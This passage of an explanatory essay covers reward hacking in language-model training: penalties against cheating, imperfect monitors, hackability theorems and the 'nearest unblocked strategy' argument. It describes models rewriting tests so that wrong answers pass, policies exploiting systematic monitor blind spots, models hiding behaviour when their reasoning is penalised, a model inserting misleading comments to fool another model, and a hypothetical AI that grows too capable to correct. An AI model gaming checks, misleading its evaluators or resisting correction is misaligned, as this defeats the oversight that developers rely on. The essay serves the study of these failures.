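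The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right for the original problem. Most models didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. But the researchers also fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2 per cent happened to cheat. After reinforcement learning, one of these models, with 7 billion parameters, cheated on 96 per cent of problems.

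They trained this model again with a penalty p for cheating:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The test passes and the arithmetic is right | 1 |
| The test passes but the arithmetic is wrong | 1 − p |
| The test fails | 0 |

Values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for p all brought cheating below 20 per cent, and larger penalties did better than smaller ones. The share of correct solutions recovered and kept rising throughout training. A strict instruction not to modify the tests also suppressed cheating, but the share of correct solutions fell to zero.

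The penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tasks, where the typical exploit was to copy expected answers from the visible tests into the program. On one benchmark, the largest penalty lowered the cheating rate among solutions that passed those tests from 38 to 15 per cent. If the policy had switched from one trick to another, this rate should have stayed level or risen. The original model's rate was 3 per cent, so the penalty removed only part of the cheating the policy had learned in training.

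### Penalties from imperfect monitors

Khalifa and colleagues cite a related 2025 benchmark that shows what happens when the check makes mistakes. Its programming problems had a loophole that let the policy define the function that tested its own solution. A 4-billion-parameter model found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and by the end of training it cheated on about 79 per cent of test problems. A penalty based on a monitor with access to the ground truth reduced that rate to about zero, and the resulting model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

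The benchmark then simulated monitors that were right less often. With 90 per cent accuracy, cheating averaged 15 per cent, because one run ended with widespread cheating. The rewards explain why. A correct solution earned 3, proper formatting earned 0.5, and the penalty took away the 3 when the monitor caught a cheat. If it caught 90 per cent of cheats, cheating earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

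on average, while an honest but wrong solution earned 0.5. On problems that the policy couldn't solve, cheating still paid.

A larger penalty would fix this particular problem. If cheating gains g when it succeeds, the monitor catches a share q of cheats, and each one caught costs c, then cheating has no average benefit over honest failure when

c > g/q

Here g is 3 and q is 0.9, so the penalty would have to exceed 3.33. But a larger penalty does more damage when the monitor flags an honest solution. In the benchmark, less accurate monitors reduced how much the policy learned about programming. A language model acting as the monitor was right only about half the time during training. It still gave some protection because it caught most cheats, but it made coding performance considerably worse.

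Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a monitor would work. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was only about 80 per cent accurate, but it prevented cheating in every run where the benchmark used it to set a penalty, and did better than the simulated monitor with 90 per cent accuracy.

### What makes a penalty hold

In Countdown-Code, the policy can pass the test with a wrong answer only by changing a file, so comparing the files before and after catches every possible cheat, including tricks nobody had thought of. One model rewrote the test, and another changed the target number. A penalty that covered only changes to the test would have left the second trick unpenalised.

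Nobody can list in advance all the texts that a learned reward scores too highly. Branwen's blacklist had this problem, and Dynalize has it too, whereas *T1* rewarded only correct answers.

When an exploit depends on a fault in the training environment, developers can often remove the fault instead of penalising the exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals, which generally call for a different reward, from environment bugs, which call for a repair, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training coding agents, found that in 43 per cent of the rewarded attempts on one set of tasks, the agent had copied from accessible reference solutions. The developers deleted the leaked solutions and protected the test files.

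They also had a problem with malformed tool calls, which a lenient judging model hadn't penalised enough. After they tightened the checks, shortened the attempts and gave every malformed call zero reward, training stayed stable for at least 100 steps. A program can recognise a malformed call exactly, just as it can recognise a changed file.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining the two approaches. The developers test each solution in a separate environment, so the policy can't interfere with the test. A judging model then examines the solutions that pass, and any it classifies as hacks get zero reward.

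The kind of mistake the judging model makes matters more than the number of mistakes. The formula c > g/q assumes that the model misses cheats at random. If it misses 10 per cent of them at random, a somewhat larger penalty is enough. If it always misses one kind of cheat, the policy can learn to use that kind, and q falls during training. At a q of 0.1, the penalty in the programming benchmark would have to exceed 30, and at zero no penalty would work. Most gibberish detectors have systematic gaps like this. For example, a repetition count misses word salad. Penalising a model's visible reasoning can also teach the model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it.

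Even with an exact check, the policy needs an honest way to earn reward. In Countdown-Code, cheating still earned 0.25 under the largest penalty, while an honest failure earned zero. If we ignore a small reward for formatting, honest work earned more on average only if the policy could solve a problem more than a quarter of the time, or more than three quarters of the time under the smallest penalty. Some problems probably remained too hard, which may be why cheating fell below 20 per cent but did not disappear.

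With GRPO, the problem is worse when a group contains no honest success. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail and the other cheats for a reward of 0.25. The cheat then has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned the full reward of 1, so the update makes cheating more likely. A penalty greater than 1 would make that advantage negative. The update would then favour failing over cheating, but the group would still contain no correct answer to learn from.

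A policy that has drifted into gibberish can also lack sensible outputs for the update to reinforce. Dynalize and *T1* both started with capable models that still produced plenty of acceptable outputs when the penalties took effect.

Khalifa and colleagues got the best result in Countdown-Code by removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and then running the same reinforcement learning without a penalty. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the policy solved about 78 per cent of the problems, more than under any of the penalties.

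## What the pattern shows about specifying a goal

The trouble with gibberish penalties resembles an older worry about specifying any goal by reward. The argument goes like this:

1. A penalty marks some outputs as unwanted.
2. It doesn't describe the wanted behaviour, so every unflagged output keeps its old reward.
3. Training moves the policy towards whichever of the remaining outputs score highest.
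4. Some of those outputs are unwanted as well.

Suppressing one unwanted output leads to another, unless the highest-scoring output left is a correct answer, in which case the penalty has worked.

The other steps are only partly true. Detectors flag some good text and miss some gibberish, so a penalty doesn't exactly match what the developers dislike. The penalty doesn't describe good text, but reward models, KL penalties and checks on the final answer each favour some of it. PPO learns only from outputs that the policy samples, and training usually ends well before the optimum. How well the argument applies therefore depends mostly on how good the rest of the reward is.

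### Rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Extra rewards can speed up learning without changing what the policy should learn, but only if they have a particular form. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment whose rewards didn't have that form. The researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

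Klassen explains the mistake with a simpler case. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back earns the cyclist 1 point, and the cyclist can repeat this without limit, eventually earning more than the 100 points for arriving.

Deducting 3 points for each step away from the goal solves the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following term to the reward whenever the learner moves from s to s′:

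F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which a reward shrinks in value for each step of delay. Over T steps, the discounted terms add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. The sum telescopes. The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign, at the end of one step, and once with a minus sign, at the start of the next, and the two cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every course of action from the same starting state therefore has its total changed by the same amount, so the best one remains the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal too.

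The theorem carries over easily to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual correspondence, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and γ is nearly always 1. Suppose a prompt has a potential of 2. One answer passes through partial texts with potentials of 5 and 1 before it ends, so its extra rewards are +3, −4 and −1. Another passes through potentials of 4 and 7, so it gets +2, +3 and −7. Both sets add up to −2. The result still holds with a KL penalty, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

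A gibberish penalty that subtracts c from one answer and nothing from another answer to the same prompt can't have this form, because potential-based terms change the total reward of both answers by the same amount. Developers could make the penalty potential-based by deducting c as soon as a loop began and adding it back when the answer ended. The policy would get earlier feedback about loops, but a looping answer would still end with its full reward, and the best policy would be the same as with no penalty.

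Leaving the optimal policy unchanged would defeat the purpose of the penalty. Developers add it to change the objective, because the reward model overrates loops and they want loops to stop being optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless we know more about the task, any change other than a potential-based term or a positive linear rescaling may produce a policy that is suboptimal under the original reward. Here the original reward is flawed, so developers want to move away from its optimum. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the new optimum is any better in true quality.

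The name "reward shaping" can make this difference easy to miss. Yang and colleagues describe shaping as steering a model without substantially altering the optimal policy, but their examples include rewards for length, format, style and readability. Such rewards usually give different totals to different answers, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover them. Yang and colleagues also warn that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit, as when the medical model padded its answers to earn a length reward.

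### When a proxy is safe to optimise

If a penalty amends the objective, developers would like to know when the amended objective is good enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict definition of "good enough". Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average true quality. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

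J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if the set of policies contains a pair, π and π′, where moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers true quality. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy cannot make true quality worse.

Ranking individual outputs correctly is not enough to make a proxy unhackable. Suppose there are three possible outputs:

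| Output | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Plain answer | 5 | 1 |
| Excellent answer | 6 | 6 |

The proxy ranks excellent answers, plain answers and gibberish in the right order. But a policy that always gives the plain answer has a true quality of 5 and a proxy reward of 1, while a policy that randomly gives excellent answers half the time and gibberish the other half averages 3 on both. The proxy therefore favours the second policy, even though its true quality is lower. Comparisons can easily produce such a proxy, because if people always choose the better text, their choices show the order of the outputs but not how much better one is than another.

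Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies only if they rank all its policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem applies to any set that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all the policies that differ from it slightly. For a single prompt, identical ranking means that the proxy must equal true quality multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A penalty that corrects one error and leaves others doesn't give the proxy that form.

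The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is the sum of each output's reward multiplied by its probability. In an open set of policies, these probabilities can shift slightly in any direction, so unless the two rewards point in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one average and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem as a special case of a wider theory that also covers agents trained in a faulty simulation of the world.

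Considering only sensible-looking policies doesn't help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, and to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. It also applies to the set of all policies within a fixed KL budget of the reference model, because if a policy is comfortably inside the budget, all sufficiently similar policies are inside it too.

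For a finite set of policies, by contrast, an imperfect but unhackable proxy nearly always exists. The original theorem required only that at least two of the policies behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this isn't quite enough. With just two policies, a proxy can only match their true ranking, reverse it or score them equally, so it can't be both useful and imperfect. The corrected theorem excludes sets whose policies differ only along a single line, as any two policies do.

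Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally. If the reward leaves out only the kitchen, a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worse for the owner. If it leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer those two clean. Informally, omissions are safe if everything omitted together matters no more than any single thing included.

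Lists of penalties seldom meet that standard. If a story loses a point for a repeated phrase but word salad gets no penalty, a good story with one repeated phrase can score lower than word salad. Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2020 result for rewards that cover only some of the features people care about. Under certain assumptions, including that each further gain in one feature requires giving up more of the others, optimising such a reward can drive true quality arbitrarily low.

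### From hackable to hacked

None of this shows that a particular training run will go wrong. Under the definition, one bad pair of policies is enough, even if the loss in quality is tiny or training would never visit either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, partly because it also counts cases where the proxy underrates excellent behaviour. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward might undervalue a solution to climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is unlikely to discover one while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by other researchers, who optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

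The theorems assume that a problem has finitely many states and that rewards depend only on the current state and action. A language model with a length limit meets both conditions, because its state includes the whole text so far. But a network can't represent every assignment of probabilities to texts, so the policies it can reach may not contain an open set. The number of reachable policies is also technically finite, because a computer stores each weight with limited precision. The finite theorem then implies that some imperfect, unhackable proxy probably exists, but not that the developers' reward model is one.

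Guarantees become possible when they cover fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only the reference policy and the new policy that is best under a repaired reward. It proves, under its own assumptions, that the repaired reward is not hackable relative to that pair. If the repaired reward rates the new policy above the reference policy, the new policy isn't worse in true quality. This guarantee is far weaker than one for all policies, but it covers the comparison developers most need when deciding whether to release a trained model.

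*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* overstates the theory when it cites Skalse and colleagues for the claim that a sufficiently capable system can always hack a reward that simplifies a real-world goal. The theorem isn't about capability, and some simplified rewards are unhackable on finite sets. Skalse and colleagues do regard learned rewards as almost certainly hackable, and they recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting and testing it before deployment.

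### Nearest unblocked strategy

The theory of hackable rewards doesn't predict which behaviour a policy will adopt after a penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicts that if a system's best option is X and its designers add a penalty to exclude X, the next-best option may be the most similar one that doesn't trigger the penalty.

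Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It then considers cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the prohibited list. Next it considers inventing a new drug, building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to do it, and running advertisements for heroin. The programmers block each plan, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. Later it becomes too capable for them to edit, and finds that it can alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

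The article gives three conditions for this pattern:

- The system plans ahead, or carries out some other search that can come upon a similar option when one is blocked.
- The domain is too rich for the designers to describe all the relevant alternatives.
- The designers haven't identified exactly what they value.

The second condition doesn't hold in noughts and crosses, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check the whole board and see that no other square is practically the same. In chess, the third doesn't hold. Nobody can list all the good moves, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so the designers don't need an endless series of patches to define good play.

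Training against a learned reward for stories or conversation meets all three conditions. PPO is a search, the range of possible texts is enormous, and the reward model identifies good text only roughly. Mathematics with an exact answer check is closer to chess, which is consistent with the cases where fixed penalties held. A search can also meet the conditions without any planning. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, and may throw it onto the left edge if the right is forbidden. A policy that writes "love love love", and then the same thing with four other words mixed in, behaves much like that program.

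The heroin story differs from gibberish training in several ways. The imaginary AI understands its options and compares plans, while PPO does neither and doesn't require the policy to have any information about the penalty. The AI gets new options by becoming more intelligent, whereas in training they appear mostly because earlier updates have made some texts more common. The story ends badly because the AI can resist correction, but a policy writing word salad can't, and anyone who reads its output can see the fault.

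Within a run, similar variants of the penalised output tend to appear first, but different nonsense can gain more if it is likely under the reference model and earns a high reward. The "nearest" unblocked output is often the most likely one that still scores well. After a loop is penalised, that may be random symbols or good prose.

In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed with Yudkowsky but questioned who would build such a system. He thought people were unlikely to maximise a goal while ruling out a few bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that approach looks doomed. Many language model developers now train with a proxy and a few ad hoc penalties, but they stop short of maximising the proxy by limiting the number of training steps and often using other restraints. This may be why the approach works as often as it does.

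### Small models, weak rewards and bad settings

Much of the evidence that suppressing one failure produces another comes from small models, such as Branwen's GPT-2 and Pang and colleagues' Sudoku policy. These failures may be due more to the models' limitations than to the reward, and one re-examined result shows that this is sometimes the case.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people without making them better at the task. In one experiment, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The proxy reward rose during training, while accuracy fell somewhat.

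In 2025 other researchers found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, which usually removed the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story during PPO, so it could score an argument only on how persuasive it sounded. When the researchers repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98 per cent of its answers.

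They then switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, had it reason before answering, gave both networks the full story and made some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose substantially with the reward. They then kept the newer set-up but removed the missing parts of the story again. Accuracy was lower than with the full story, but the old pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So one or more of the newer model, the reasoning step and the smaller fixes was enough to remove the hacking, but the researchers didn't test these separately.

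The re-examination covers one of the original settings and doesn't repeat the study with human judges. The original authors replied that many developers still have to shorten texts, and that a judge without the story represents a person who has no time to read it. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result mainly weakens the claim that ordinary training produces this behaviour by default.

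The same faulty set-up shows how a penalty can treat a symptom without fixing its cause. Developers who saw a policy always answering "A" could have penalised uneven use of the letters. The policy might then have answered "A" and "B" equally often without becoming more accurate, because neither network had the information to tell which answer was right. Giving both networks the story removed the need for a penalty.

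Better models haven't solved this problem, though. A leading reward model of 2026 still overrated gibberish, and the much larger policy in the Dynalize experiment kept finding exploits. A more capable learner can also find exploits that weaker ones miss. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent playing NetHack, a dungeon game, that had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. It achieved an unprecedented 40 per cent success rate by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate. Hallucination makes every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance, and the program recorded a success when one of them happened to look like the Oracle. Earlier methods had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

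Scale probably affects which failures occur more than whether failures occur. As models improve, random symbols and endless loops seem to become less common, and fluent but unhelpful habits make up a larger share of the failures. This is encouraging for gibberish penalties, but less so for the broader approach of fixing a reward by listing its faults.

### Patches in ordinary engineering

Engineers routinely build something, see how it fails and fix the fault. *AI Finds A Way* describes several cases where one fix was enough. In one, an agent playing Pokémon Red earned a reward whenever the screen looked new. It left the house, then stopped in the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. The developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

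Another case involved two language models, one writing programming puzzles and the other labelling the skills each puzzle required. The first began adding comments that claimed skills the code didn't need, and the second copied the claims. The researchers hid the comments from the labelling model, so it had to judge the code itself. Penalising false comments instead would have left the labelling model reading text that the other model could use to mislead it.

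Both repairs changed how the system measured success, which removed the reward for a whole class of behaviour. A ban on standing near flowers would not have removed the reward for behaviour involving water or passers-by.

Agents sometimes find new exploits after an old one is patched. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, also described in *AI Finds A Way*, the hiders first won by carrying a wall and running away for ever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalised agents for leaving it. The agents then developed tactics the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways, but they also learned to ride on boxes and push ramps out through the walls.

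A second series of failures, in the battle game StarCraft II, is weaker evidence. Agents that earned rewards for damage let enemy shields recover so that they could damage the shields again. *AI Finds A Way* says that after this was fixed, agents learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them, so that the game's own capable AI took over their units. But one of the researchers says the second exploit appeared in early experiments without the damage rewards. The exploit may therefore have changed because the reward was different, not because of the fix.

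The comparison with ordinary engineering doesn't fully hold during training. Fixing a bug doesn't usually change the rest of a program, but a policy keeps learning after developers add a penalty. Each update favours whatever now scores best, so earlier tests may not cover the policy's new behaviour. Once training stops, developers can examine the fixed policy, filter its outputs and correct faults much as they would in other software. This is another reason to test the policy itself, as Skalse and colleagues advise, instead of trusting its reward.

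### A modest claim and a strong one

Developers should expect one exploit to replace another when a policy can reach many exploits and the detectors cover only a few. The formula for the optimal policy supports this claim if enough unpenalised nonsense scores highly enough. The cases of Branwen and Dynalize also support it, though neither is a controlled test. The claim depends on the detector as much as on the reward model, and Branwen's detector, a list of exact strings, was very narrow. A run with many reachable exploits, a narrow detector and no replacement would count against the claim, especially if it happened repeatedly.

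Yudkowsky comes close to the strong claim that no list of penalties can suffice. He argues that because human values are complex, the problem will return each time designers add a patch and the system's options then expand. He also thinks labelled examples of bad behaviour won't solve it, because they are unlikely to cover everything that matters.

Taken literally, the strong claim is false, because a length limit makes the number of possible outputs finite and a complete list of the bad ones would work. But nobody could write that list, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10¹²² texts of just 24 tokens. A short rule could instead flag everything except good text, but writing it requires a description of good text, which the developers lacked. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a single instruction would be enough if a system's concept of "low-value" covered everything that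 really is of low value.

Fixed penalties were also enough in *T1*, for as long as training lasted, and nearly enough in Countdown-Code. These cases don't seem to refute the strong claim, because an exact check already identified correct answers there and the penalties were little needed. But setting them aside narrows the claim to rewards that overrate an open-ended range of outputs. The evidence for that narrower claim is suggestive, since Dynalize was still adding penalties near the end of training and retraining the reward model didn't stop the hacking. But one short run can't show that a list of penalties would never be complete, and even an incomplete list worked better than none.

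The strong claim is more plausible for a list that developers carry over to later, more capable models. A list can be adequate for one policy because that policy never reaches the exploits missing from the list. A different policy may reach them, as the NetHack agent did with the hallucination trick. The first run's results would not have revealed these omissions, because the exploits never occurred in that run.

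Yudkowsky suggests whitelisting known good kinds of behaviour instead of prohibiting known bad ones. Language models already use whitelists for some narrow tasks. Yang and colleagues describe systems that block any token that would break a required grammar, so every output is well formed. This prevents malformed database queries and tool calls without a penalty, though a well-formed query can still request the wrong data. Nobody has a grammar that defines a good story. The nearest substitute is the KL penalty, which does little to prevent loops.
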